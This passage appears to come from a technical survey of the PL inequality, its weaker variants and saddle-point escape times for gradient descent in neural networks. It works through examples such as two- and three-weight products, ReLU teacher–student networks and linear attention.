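These arguments don't settle whether the inequality holds close to the minimisers. For functions with continuous second derivatives, Rebjock and Boumal's *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) proves that PL holds near a local minimum exactly when the Morse–Bott property does, meaning that the minimisers form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. The error bound and quadratic growth are also equivalent to PL near a local minimum, although quadratic growth is weaker in general. PL therefore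 fails near minimisers where the loss grows more slowly than quadratically in even one direction away from them.

This happens in a simple network studied in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020), where a student with n neurons is trained to match a teacher with k neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input and a weight vector and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and each network sums its neurons' outputs. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The loss is the expected squared difference between the two networks' outputs over Gaussian inputs.

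When n = k, each student neuron must match one teacher neuron, so there are n! isolated minima, one for each ordering. Every Hessian eigenvalue at these minima is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, so the loss is strongly convex and satisfies PL near each one.

With even one extra neuron, PL fails arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no student neuron is zero. At such a minimum, at least two student neurons point in the direction of the same teacher neuron v, with weights a₁v and a₂v that belong to a group adding up to v. Now shift one by εw and the other by −εw, where w is perpendicular to v. On inputs that activate both neurons the shifts cancel, and on inputs that activate neither they have no effect. The output changes only on a thin wedge of inputs that activate just one of the two. The wedge has probability of order ε, and the error on it is also of order ε, which gives:

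- a loss of order ε · ε² = ε³;
- a gradient of order at most ε · ε = ε², with a square of order at most ε⁴;
- a PL ratio of order at most ε, which tends to zero at the minimum.

The loss grows only cubically in this direction, so the failure also follows from Rebjock and Boumal's equivalence.

Yet extra neurons make this problem easier to solve. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, gradient descent often got stuck in non-global minima when n = k. It got stuck much less often with one extra neuron, and never with two in networks of up to 20 neurons. Safran and colleagues partly explain this. If the lengths of the student's weight vectors at a non-global minimum add up to at most k, splitting some neuron in two can turn the minimum into a saddle point from which the loss can decrease. They could not prove that all non-global minima meet this condition, but all those found in their experiments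 with 6 to 100 neurons did.

They also showed that the bad directions near a global minimum are rare. The loss curves upward away from the minimum unless the shifts of the neurons that share a teacher nearly cancel. Training can therefore be easy even if PL fails at some points near the minimum, because a run may never visit them.

### Restricting the region or path, or letting the constant vary

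One way to weaken the inequality is to require it only on part of the space. In the two-weight example, uv is at least 1 − √(2c) wherever the loss is at most c, for any c below ½. Since u² + v² is at least 2uv, PL holds in this region with constant 2(1 − √(2c)). The constant is 1 for c = ⅛ and falls to zero as c approaches ½, the loss at the saddle. The region therefore covers the final descent but not the departure from the saddle. Excluding only a disc of radius r around the saddle gives a constant of r², but one then has to prove that the run stays out of the disc.

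Another response is to require the inequality only at the points that a run visits, which is all the convergence proof uses. The difficulty is then to show that the PL ratio stays away from zero along the path. In the two-weight flow, this follows from the conservation of u² − v², because u² + v² is never smaller than |u² − v²|.

The constant may also be replaced by a factor that depends on the point. For the two-weight loss, ½‖∇f‖² = (u² + v²)(f − f*) holds everywhere, including at the saddle, where both sides are zero. Such non-uniform inequalities are important in reinforcement learning, where the factor can become tiny when a policy has settled on a wrong action. They give a convergence rate only when combined with a lower bound on the factor along the run.

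### Changing the inequality

The remaining approach is to replace the inequality. In the table, x* is a fixed minimiser and x_p is the minimiser nearest to x. The loss f is the average of the losses f_i on individual training examples, f_i* is the lowest value of f_i, and σ² is the average of f* − f_i*. The last column gives the largest possible gap f − f* at a critical point.

| Condition | Requirement | Highest critical point above f* |
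|---|---|---|
| Semiglobal PL | ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ_ρ(f − f*) wherever f − f* ≤ ρ, for every ρ | 0 |
| Quasar convexity | ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ θ(f(x) − f*) | 0 |
| Aiming | ⟨∇f(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ θf(x), with f* = 0 | 0 |
| PL above a threshold ε | ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − f* − ε) | ε |
| α-β condition | ⟨∇f_i(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ α(f_i(x) − f_i(x_p)) − β(f_i(x) − f_i*) for every i | βσ²/(α − β) |

The gradient is zero at a critical point, so the left side of every row is zero there (for the α-β condition, after averaging over the examples). A condition can therefore hold at a saddle only if its right side includes an allowance that covers the saddle's height. The same allowance appears in the convergence guarantee.

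**Semiglobal PL.** Some losses have no saddles but violate the global inequality because their slope stays bounded as the loss grows without limit. *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) gives an example from control theory, the loss (1 + k²)/(2k) for steering a simple system with feedback strength k > 0. Its minimum is 1, at k = 1, and the PL ratio is (k + 1)²/(4k³). This ratio is 1 at the minimum and about 0.03 at k = 10, and tends to zero as k grows. Gradient flow from k = 10 at first lowers the loss at a nearly constant rate of about ¼ per unit of time, and exponential decay begins only near the minimum. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, can behave the same way.

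The semiglobal inequality allows the constant μ_ρ to shrink as the permitted loss ρ grows. The loss never rises above its starting value during a run, so the run still converges linearly if f is L-smooth, but at a rate that depends on where it starts. Sontag proves that the structure theorem still holds, so smooth semiglobal PL functions are still f* plus the squared norm of a submersion. Global quadratic growth and a single exponential rate for all starting points no longer hold.

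A smooth, non-constant function is semiglobally PL exactly when a suitable increasing rescaling of its gap f − f* is globally PL. Such a rescaling changes the steepness of the loss without moving its critical points. The semiglobal inequality therefore allows slow progress at high loss but still excludes saddle points.

Sontag also shows that the inequality must hold at every level of loss. The function tanh(x²) satisfies the PL inequality near its minimum at zero and has no other critical point, but its slope vanishes as the loss approaches 1. At x = 3 the slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so gradient descent started there would hardly move. The semiglobal condition also excludes this plateau, which contains no saddle point.

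**Quasar convexity and aiming.** These two conditions concern the direction of the gradient and not only its length. Under quasar convexity, each small step along the negative gradient moves towards the minimiser x*. Along the gradient flow,

d/dt ½‖x − x*‖² = −⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ −θ(f(x) − f*).

The squared distance cannot become negative, and the loss never rises, so integrating over a time T gives

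f(x(T)) − f* ≤ ‖x(0) − x*‖²/(2θT).

This rate, of order 1/T, matches the one for convex functions and is slower than the linear rate under PL, but quasar-convexity covers functions that are too flat for PL near the minimum. For example, x⁴ is quasar-convex with θ = 4 but not PL, because its PL ratio tends to zero at the minimum. The "toilet flush" function is PL but not quasar-convex, so neither condition implies the other.

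The aiming condition uses the nearest minimiser x_p in place of a fixed one, which suits losses whose minimisers form a curve or surface. It gives a similar 1/T rate. For the two-weight loss it fails at the saddle, as PL does, but the largest θ that satisfies it differs between the two starting points near the saddle. This θ is about 0.04 at (0.01, 0.01), where the gradient step moves towards a minimum, and about 0.0002 at (0.01, −0.01), where the step moves towards the saddle.

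**PL above a threshold.** Subtracting a fixed allowance ε from the gap f − f* makes the inequality constrain the gradient only where the loss exceeds f* + ε, so critical points can exist at or below that level. The usual proof then applies with f − f* − ε in place of f − f*, and gradient descent on an L-smooth loss approaches or passes the level f* + ε at a linear rate.

The two-weight loss equals ½ at its saddle, so ε must be at least ½. With ε = ½, the inequality holds on the whole plane with μ = 1, because u² + v² is at least 2|uv|. It then guarantees that the loss falls to ½ at a linear rate, but this also holds for runs that converge to the saddle.

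### The α-β condition

Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, designed a condition to allow saddle points and local minima. They objected that existing proofs that networks satisfy PL or the aiming condition need unrealistic widths. The weakest width requirement they knew of grows slightly faster than N^{3/2} for N training examples, which would mean billions of parameters even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits.

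Their condition has two positive parameters, α > β. Rearranging its right side shows what β does:

⟨∇f_i(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f_i(x) − f_i(x_p)) − β(f_i(x_p) − f_i*).

The last bracket is the loss on example i that remains at the minimiser x_p, beyond the lowest value that example could have on its own. It is positive when the model has to compromise between examples. Averaging over all examples gives

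⟨∇f(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f(x) − f*) − βσ².

This is the aiming condition with an allowance of βσ². Setting the gradient to zero shows that no critical point lies more than βσ²/(α − β) above the minimum, which is the limit in the table.

The convergence theorem is for SGD with a constant step size γ of at most (α − β)/(2L), where every f_i is L-smooth. After K steps, the smallest expected gap among the points visited is at most

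D²/(γ(α − β)K) + 2Lγσ²/(α − β) + 2βσ²/(α − β),

where D is the initial distance to the nearest minimiser. More steps reduce the first term and a smaller step size reduces the second, but neither affects the third. Islamov and colleagues argue that such a term is unavoidable, because SGD started near a local minimum with small steps may stay there.

However, the term is exactly twice the height that the condition permits for a critical point. A run that stayed at a saddle forever would therefore satisfy the bound, so the theorem does not prove that SGD escapes.

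Their own example of a loss with a saddle makes this concrete. It is the average of

f₁ = 1 − e^{−x²−y²} and f₂ = 1 − e^{−(x−2)²−(y−2)²},

which has two equally deep wells, near (0, 0) and (2, 2), and a saddle halfway between them at (1, 1). The loss is about 0.50 at the bottom of each well and 0.86 at the saddle, a difference of 0.36. The third term must therefore be at least 0.73. But the loss is below 1 everywhere, so the gap can never exceed about 0.50, and the theorem guarantees nothing that was not already true before training.

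On the whole plane the constants are far worse. Islamov and colleagues state that the condition holds for some α with β = α − 8. Far from both wells, on the side of the first, the gradients approach 0 and both losses approach 1, so the condition for f₁ becomes αf₁(x_p) ≥ 8. The minimiser x_p is about 0.001 from the centre of the first well, and f₁(x_p) is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. So α must be above eight million, which makes the third term larger than one million.

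Under interpolation, σ² is zero and the unwanted term disappears. The limit on critical points is then also zero, so the condition excludes saddles, as PL does. The two-weight network can fit its single training example exactly, so it violates the α-β condition at its saddle for every choice of α and β.

Without interpolation, the condition is easy to satisfy. Islamov and colleagues prove it on any bounded region for a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, and for matrix factorisation with noisy data. For other losses, such as squared error, they also assume that no minimiser of f minimises the loss on any single example. This makes the last bracket in the rearranged condition always positive. For any loss with continuous gradients on a bounded region, we can then make the right side as negative as necessary by increasing β while holding α − β fixed. We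 therefore learn little about the shape of the loss from the existence of suitable α and β.

If βσ²/(α − β) is small compared with the initial gap, the theorem guarantees real progress even when the loss has saddles and local minima. Global PL cannot give such a guarantee. But if the loss has a saddle at height h above its minimum, no choice of α and β can bring the guaranteed gap below 2h. Islamov and colleagues fitted pairs of α and β to training runs of real networks, though only at the points those runs visited.

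## How fast gradient descent leaves a saddle point

Measuring the loss relative to its value at the saddle point, instead of its minimum, helps bound the time a run spends near the saddle. The Łojasiewicz inequality centred on the saddle compares the gradient with this difference in loss, and both shrink to zero at the saddle.

### The drop below the saddle

Let s be a saddle and let g = f(s) − f(x) be the drop, the amount by which the loss at x is below its value at s. *Gradient Flow in Morse and Analytic Settings* (2023) states the inequality for real-analytic functions with an exponent θ of at least ½ and less than 1. Along the gradient flow it gives

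dg/dt = ‖∇f‖² ≥ c²g^{2θ}.

Integrating from an initial drop g₀ to a larger drop g₁ bounds the time T that this takes:

- if θ = ½, T ≤ (1/c²) log(g₁/g₀);
- if θ > ½, T ≤ (g₀^{−(2θ−1)} − g₁^{−(2θ−1)}) / ((2θ − 1)c²).

Dividing the initial drop g₀ by ten adds a fixed amount, 2.3/c², to the bound on the escape time when θ = ½. When θ = ⅔, it roughly doubles the bound, because the leading term is proportional to g₀^{−1/3}.

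The argument works only if g₀ is positive, so the run must already be below the saddle's value. A run above that value can converge to the saddle and still satisfy the same inequality, as the two-weight flow from (0.01, −0.01) does.

Most of the literature uses the inequality at points above the critical value. *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) and *Resolution of singularities and geometric proofs of the Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2017) both prove that the flow converges when it starts close enough to a critical point, but they assume that this point is a local minimum. Lee and colleagues require the inequality only above the critical value, which is enough for their convergence rates but gives no information about g.

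A run that starts above the saddle's value may still pass below it. The flow from (1, −0.999) crosses the saddle's level near (0.045, 0), where the gradient has length 0.045. Since g is zero at the crossing, the inequality does not guarantee any progress there, and showing that the run crosses requires a separate argument.

The run must also stay where the inequality holds until the loss has fallen by g₁. If it leaves this neighbourhood early, the distance it has travelled gives a lower bound on how much the loss has fallen. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a flow that moves a distance r in time T lowers the loss by at least r²/T. Jin and colleagues call the corresponding lemma for gradient descent "improve or localize", because a run that lowers the loss only a little must stay close to where it started.

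### Two layers and three layers

Suppose both weights of ½(uv − 1)² start at 0.01. They remain equal, and their common value w follows dw/dt = w(1 − w²). The time needed to reach 0.5 is

∫ dw/(w(1 − w²)) from 0.01 to 0.5, or about 4.06.

For the saddle-centred bound, let p = uv. The drop is g = p − p²/2, and the squared gradient norm is (u² + v²)(1 − p)², which is at least 2p(1 − p)². For p between 0 and ¼, the squared norm is therefore at least 9g/7, so the inequality holds with θ = ½ and c² = 9/7. The drop grows from 0.0001 to 0.219, so the bound is (7/9) log(0.219/0.0001), or about 6.

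Over the same stretch the loss falls from 0.4999 to 0.281. The lowest PL ratio on the path, 0.0002, guarantees this fall only within log(0.4999/0.281)/0.0004, or about 1,440. Because the gap never exceeds ½, the rate of decrease guaranteed by this ratio is never above 0.0002, while the true rate rises from 0.0002 to 0.28. The saddle-centred inequality captures most of this acceleration because its guaranteed rate is proportional to g, which grows by a factor of more than 2,000.

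With three layers the loss is ½(xyz − 1)², and the Hessian at the origin is zero. Equal weights w follow dw/dt = w²(1 − w³), so their relative growth rate is about w. Starting from 0.01, where that rate is only 0.01, the weights take about 90 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss there is still 0.499. In about eight more units, the weights reach 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.38.

The exponent follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. With p = xyz, the drop is again p − p²/2, and

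‖∇f‖² = (x²y² + y²z² + x²z²)(1 − p)² ≥ 3p^{4/3}(1 − p)².

For p between 0 and ⅛ this is at least 2.5g^{4/3}, so θ = ⅔ and c² = 2.5. The resulting bound is about 117.

| Time for equal weights to reach 0.5 | From 0.01 | From 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, actual | 4.06 | 6.36 |
| Two layers, saddle-centred bound | 5.98 | 9.56 |
| Two layers, bound from the lowest PL ratio | 1,440 | 144,000 |
| Three layers, actual | 98 | 998 |
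| Three layers, saddle-centred bound | 117 | 1,196 |
| Three layers, bound from the lowest PL ratio | 4.5 million | 45 billion |

The same calculation for a product of L weights gives θ = 1 − 1/L. If all the weights start at ε, the initial drop is about ε^L, and for L ≥ 3 the bound grows as ε^{−(L−2)}.

In this example too, gradient descent can converge to the saddle if it starts above the saddle's value. From (−0.01, −0.01, −0.01), all three weights approximately follow −1/(100 + t) and converge to the origin. Achour and colleagues proved that the set of such starting points has zero volume, but their theorem gives no escape time for the other runs.

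The argument carries over to gradient descent with finite steps. With step size 1/L, where L is now the smoothness constant, the descent lemma shows that the drop g grows by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L) per step. If θ = ½, each step multiplies g by at least 1 + c²/(2L). In the two-weight example with L = 4, this bound guarantees that the weights get from 0.01 to 0.5 within 52 steps. Gradient descent takes 18.

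### What negative curvature guarantees

At a strict saddle, the Hessian determines the constant c. Suppose that f is exactly quadratic near s, with downward curvatures γ₁, γ₂, … along coordinates y₁, y₂, …. The drop is at most ½Σγᵢyᵢ², since upward-curving directions only reduce it, and the squared gradient norm is at least Σγᵢ²yᵢ². The inequality therefore holds below the saddle with θ = ½ and c² = 2γ, where γ is the smallest downward curvature. In the two-weight example, γ is 1, and c² approaches 2 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

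For a general function, θ = ½ holds near any critical point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) combines this with the avoidance of strict saddles to prove that a simplified loss converges exponentially once the flow is near its limit. The proof does not bound how long the flow takes to get near that limit.

A strict saddle whose Hessian also has a zero eigenvalue can have a larger exponent. For −y² − z⁴ the exponent is ¾, because on the z-axis the drop is z⁴ and the gradient has length 4|z|³. Runs that start on that axis leave slowly, but almost all others speed up along y. The exponent describes the slowest direction, so the bound can be loose for a random start.

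Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. Their theorem requires no information about g₀, but it doesn't limit how long escape takes. Near the saddle, the stable manifold lies in a surface of lower dimension than the space, so it has zero volume. To extend this to the whole space, they run gradient descent backwards. With a step size below 1/L, each step is an invertible smooth map, so the set of starting points that eventually land on the surface also has zero volume.

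This proof fails at a degenerate saddle, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. No displacement from the saddle then grows to first order, and the surface may have the full dimension of the space. The theorem therefore does not cover the origin of a three-layer network.

The smoothness assumptions also exclude ReLU networks, whose loss lacks second derivatives at some points and whose gradient has no global Lipschitz constant. In *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022) relaxed the requirement that each step be invertible everywhere, allowing exceptions on a set of zero volume. They used this weaker condition to prove that gradient descent almost surely avoids most saddles when training networks with one input and one hidden layer to match a straight line.

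The guarantee of reaching a global minimum is much narrower. It applies only to runs whose loss converges to a value below a threshold, in which case that value must be zero. For an even number N of hidden neurons, the threshold is the loss of the best constant prediction divided by (N − 1)⁴. With ten neurons, this is 1/6,561 of the best constant prediction's loss.

A random start can lead to a drop g₀ that is positive but extremely small. Du and colleagues proved an exponential delay for a function on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in turn before it reaches one of 2^d minima. The starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]^d, and the smoothness constants grow only polynomially with d.

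Gradient descent takes longer to leave each successive saddle because it arrives closer to each one than to the one before. While it is near one saddle, the coordinate along which it must leave the next one shrinks. Du and colleagues illustrate the rates with x₁² − x₂² and step size ¼, where x₁ halves at every step and x₂ grows by half. A coordinate that halves for T steps and then grows by half at each step needs about 1.7T steps to return to its original size. The number of steps spent at the i-th saddle therefore grows as κ^i for some κ above 1. The saddle-centred bound still holds at each saddle, but log(1/g₀) grows geometrically from one to the next.

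**Adding noise.** A small random displacement near a saddle removes this problem, since the new position very likely has a non-negligible component along the direction of descent. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a method that runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current position. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a fixed number of further steps, the method stops and returns the point from before the displacement.

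The proof shows that gradient descent remains stuck only if it starts in a thin, possibly curved layer of the ball. If two points in the ball are separated along the direction of most negative curvature by at least δ/(2√d) times the ball's radius, gradient descent must escape from at least one of them. The layer is therefore so thin that the displacement lands in it with probability at most of order δ.

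The guarantee assumes that f is L-smooth and that its Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, meaning that the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. With probability at least 1 − δ the method returns a point where

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and every Hessian eigenvalue is at least −√(ρε),

after a number of steps of order

(L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²) · log⁴(dLΔ/(ε²δ)),

where Δ is any upper bound on f(x₀) − f*. Apart from the logarithmic factor, plain gradient descent needs the same number of steps merely to find a small gradient. The waiting time after each displacement is of order L/√(ρε), again up to a logarithm. The saddle-centred bound gives the same scale, since with downward curvature γ the drop grows by a factor of at least 1 + γ/L per step, and the method only has to escape when γ is at least √(ρε).

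Earlier bounds for noisy gradient descent grew at least as fast as d³ or d⁴, which made them useless for a network with millions of weights. In 2019 Jin and colleagues simplified the method by adding Gaussian noise at every step, and extended the analysis to stochastic gradients. With stochastic gradients, the number of steps is of order ε⁻⁴ if the gradient on each random sample is Lipschitz and dε⁻⁴ otherwise, up to logarithmic factors.

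Once gradient descent is past the saddles, local conditions near the minima can speed it up. The 2017 paper applies this to factorising a d × d matrix of rank r as UUᵀ, starting from the saddle point U = 0. If κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest non-zero singular value, the escape phase takes order rκ⁴ steps up to logarithms, and the final phase converges linearly in order κ log(1/ε) steps.

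Noise does not extend the guarantee to degenerate saddles, because they already pass the test for a satisfactory endpoint, and points near them can pass too. In the three-layer example at (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the gradient has length 0.00017 and the lowest Hessian eigenvalue is about −0.02. Near the origin ρ is about 1.15, so with ε = 0.001 a point passes if its gradient has length at most 0.001 and its lowest eigenvalue is at least −0.034. The method may therefore return (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), where the loss is 0.499999. The saddle-centred inequality still guarantees escape from there in a time of 117.

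### Networks that start from small weights

Whether a network starts near a saddle depends on the size of its initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) considers networks of width w whose weights have initial variance w^{−γ}, where γ is now a chosen exponent. For γ < 1, a wide network starts much closer to a global minimum than to any saddle. For γ > 1, it starts closer to a saddle, because the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks as w^{−(γ−1)/2} while the distance to the global minima stays of order 1.

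If α multiplies all the initial weights, the time to escape from the origin grows as log(1/α) for two layers and as α^{−(L−2)} for L layers, which matches the exponents for products of single weights. The paper also describes how, as α tends to zero, the run leaves along the fastest escape route, on which the network behaves like one with a single neuron per layer. With two layers, the weights grow exponentially. With more layers, their norm follows (s(L − 2)(T − t))^{−1/(L−2)} for a speed s and a time T, so it stays small for a long time and then rises sharply.

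This has been proved to happen with probability 1 for networks with up to three layers. For deeper networks, the probability is only known to be at least ½, because the run might get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. After that, the run is conjectured to go from saddle to saddle, raising the rank of the network's map by one each time. In an experiment with four layers and a target matrix of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus.

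The conjecture is hard to prove for two reasons. First, gradient descent may approach the next saddle from a direction that makes escape slow, as in the example of Du and colleagues. Second, with more than two layers, the next saddle curves upward in some directions and is flat to second order in every escape direction, so its structure differs from the origin's.

However, successive saddles do not always compound the delay. Suppose two independent copies of the two-weight network have targets 1 and ½, and all the weights start small and equal. The second pair grows at rate ½ even while the first is still escaping, so its plateau lasts only about twice as long as the first pair's. In the function of Du and colleagues, by contrast, the later coordinates shrink while the earlier ones escape.

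**Counting the small layers.** Total depth does not determine the delay if some layers start at normal size. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks whose first r layers have weights of size ε and whose other layers have weights of order 1. They proved that the escape time is of order

- 1/Γ for r = 1;
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2;
- ε^{−(r−2)}/Γ for r ≥ 3,

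where Γ is the length of the average of the input times the target output. The theorem covers smooth activation functions that are zero at zero and have positive slope there, such as tanh.

The three-weight example shows why the delay depends only on the layers that start small. If x and y start at 0.01 but z starts at 1, then x and y reach 0.5 in about 4.0 units of time instead of 98. The nearby critical point is now (0, 0, 1), where the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1. This saddle is strict, so the delay grows only logarithmically as the starting values of x and y shrink.

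Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6. They fitted one constant for each r at the smallest ε, and the predictions closely matched the escape times at the other scales. The law requires Γ > 0. For example, if the target is x² and the inputs are symmetric about zero, Γ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

Extra layers can lengthen the first plateau but shorten the later stages of training. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) derive the same escape times for uniformly small weights, then measure time from the end of the escape. When much of the target depends on directions in which the inputs vary little, the loss after the escape falls as a steeper power of time in deeper networks. For easier targets, the power is the same at every depth.

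During the first plateau, a network's weights may change direction while their size and the loss barely change. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) proves this for networks whose output quadruples when all the weights double. These include ReLU networks with two trainable layers, whatever their total depth. If the weights start at size δ, their norm stays below √δ for a time proportional to log(1/δ), so the plateau lasts at least that long.

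For squared loss, the drop in loss near the origin is approximately the sum over the training examples of the target times the network's output. Kumar and Haupt show that the weights approach a direction in which this sum is stationary for a given weight norm. Along such a direction the norm grows exponentially, at twice the value of the sum for weights of norm 1. Their theorem also allows the weights to shrink much closer to zero instead. The sum can be negative at the start, and the loss is then above its value at the saddle, where the inequality permits convergence to the origin.

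*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) identifies which neurons make escape possible at later saddles. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, these "escape neurons" have an output weight of zero, so changing only their input weights has no effect. But changing such a neuron's input weights by δ in a suitable direction, and its output weight by δ or −δ, lowers the loss by an amount of order δ². The same mechanism operates in the two-weight network, where the loss falls when both factors of a product grow together.

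Wu and colleagues prove that in these networks a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons. Every saddle, even one at a kink in the loss, therefore has a direction in which the loss falls quadratically, as at a strict saddle. Flat saddles like the origin in a three-layer network do not occur. The result does not bound the escape time, since the theorems for smooth losses do not apply at kinks.

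In one experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons was trained on five examples, with initial weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a step size of 0.001. The loss left its first plateau after about 42,000 steps and its second after about 152,000, and each time the tiny weights of a group of neurons grew to normal size. The third plateau was a local minimum. By then, the only neurons that still had tiny weights were inactive on all five examples, so their gradients were zero and their weights could not grow.

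## Proofs that the inequality holds along the training path

If a training run succeeds, the PL inequality usually holds along its path. Suppose gradient flow on a smooth loss converges to a global minimum near which the inequality holds. Some positive constant then works along the whole path, because the gradient is never zero before the run gets close to the minimum, and the local inequality covers the rest. A constant is therefore useful in a convergence proof only if we can find it without first knowing that the run converges.

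Most such proofs identify a region where the PL ratio has a positive lower bound, show that training starts in the region or enters it, and then show that training stays there. The lower bound often takes only a short calculation, and a suitable choice of starting weights can be enough for the second step. Showing that training stays in the region is usually the hardest step, because the PL inequality does not constrain the gradient's direction, but entering the region can be harder if the weights start near a saddle.

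### Unequal weights in the two-weight example

For f(u,v) = ½(uv − 1)², the gradient flow conserves u² − v², so the PL ratio u² + v² never falls below |u₀² − v₀²|. This gives

f(t) ≤ f(0) exp(−2|u₀² − v₀²|t).

From (0, 5), the bound is ½e^{−50t}, which is nearly exact because the PL ratio only rises from 25 to 25.08 on the way to the minimum. From (1, −0.999), which is almost on the line that leads to the saddle, the bound is very loose. It guarantees that the loss falls from 2 to 0.01 within about 1,300 units of time, but the flow takes only about 8.2.

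For weights of equal size, the bound reduces to f(t) ≤ f(0). No bound that depends only on the difference in size can be stronger here, because that difference is zero at both (a, a) and (a, −a), and the flow from one reaches a minimum while the flow from the other converges to the saddle.

Finite steps also weaken the argument. A gradient descent step with step size η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − 2η²f. With η = ¼, each step near the saddle removes about 6% of the difference, so a proof for gradient descent must also bound the number of these steps.

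### Chatterjee's criterion

A run also stays in a region if its path is too short to reach the edge. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, turns this into a test at the starting point. Let f be a loss that is never negative, and let α(x₀, r) be the infimum of ‖∇f‖²/f over the ball of radius r around x₀, leaving out points where f is zero. This is twice the PL constant on the ball, with f* replaced by zero. The criterion is that some r satisfies

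4f(x₀) < r²α(x₀, r).

While the flow is in the ball, the PL inequality limits the length of its path to at most 2√(f(x₀)/α). The criterion ensures that this bound is less than r, so the flow never reaches the edge. The loss then decays at least as fast as e^{−αt}, and the path converges to a point in the ball where the loss is zero. Chatterjee does not assume in advance that such a point exists, and proves the same result for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

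In the two-weight example, let R be the distance from the start to the saddle. A ball of radius r < R comes within R − r of the saddle, so α = 2(R − r)². The best choice is r = R/2, and the criterion becomes

|u₀v₀ − 1| < (u₀² + v₀²)/4.

If the flow starts at (a, a) with a at most 1, this means 1 − a² < a²/2, so a must be above about 0.82. But the flow converges to (1, 1) from any positive a.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary because it depends on the whole ball, while the flow uses only a small part of it. The ball has to contain a minimum and exclude the saddle. From (a, a), the nearest minimum is (1, 1), and for a ≤ ½ it is at least as far away as the saddle, so no ball meets both conditions. The flow heads straight away from the saddle, but α depends on the flattest point in the ball, which lies behind the start, toward the saddle. For a between ½ and 0.82, some balls contain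 the minimum and exclude the saddle, but the estimate of the path length combines the highest loss on the path with the lowest ratio in the ball, which makes it too long for the criterion to hold.

The table compares both arguments with the one based on loss, which gives a PL constant of 2(1 − √(2f(0))) if the initial loss is below the saddle's loss of ½.

| Start | Flow converges to | PL constant from u² − v² | PL constant from starting loss | Chatterjee's criterion |
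|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | minimum | 25 | none | holds |
| (1, −0.999) | minimum | 0.002 | none | fails |
| (0.9, 0.9) | minimum | none | 1.62 | holds |
| (0.01, 0.01) | minimum | none | 0.0002 | fails |
| (1.5, 1.5) | minimum | none | none | fails |
| (1, −1) | saddle | none | none | fails |

None of the three arguments covers the starting point (1.5, 1.5), although training from there is easy. The flow moves down the diagonal to (1, 1), and the PL ratio falls only from 4.5 to 2.

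Chatterjee's criterion is better suited to choosing starting weights than to explaining how training escapes saddle points or collapsed regions. Many proofs for neural networks rely on very wide layers to obtain a region where the PL inequality holds. Chatterjee keeps the width and depth fixed and instead assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples. The activation functions must be smooth, strictly increasing and zero at zero, and the loss is the mean squared error.

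Training starts with all biases and first-layer weights at zero, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and large positive output weights. The network initially returns 0 for every input, so its starting loss is the mean squared label regardless of the size of the output weights. Larger output weights increase the gradient with respect to the first layer, which raises α, so the criterion holds when the output weights are large enough. The positive hidden weights prevent the contributions of different paths through the network from cancelling. In the two-weight example, the corresponding initialization is u = 0 and v > 2.

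This initialization is therefore collapsed but far from any saddle. In Chatterjee's experiments, networks also trained substantially faster from it than from standard random initializations at the same width. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent, not SGD, and does not apply when there are more examples than input dimensions, which is the usual case in deep learning.

### One layer of linear attention

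A proof for training that starts close to a saddle comes from work on in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied a single attention layer without the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into attention weights. Each prompt contains N inputs x_i with labels y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩, and another input x_query whose label the model must predict. A new vector w is drawn for each prompt, and the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Λ.

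From the starting weights they chose, only a d × d matrix U and a single number c ever differ from zero among the weights that affect the prediction, which is

c · (1/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ U x_query.

The matrix U and the number c play the roles of u and v. Up to a constant, the loss averaged over all possible prompts is

ℓ(U, c) = ½c² tr(ΓΛUΛUᵀ) − c tr(Λ²Uᵀ),

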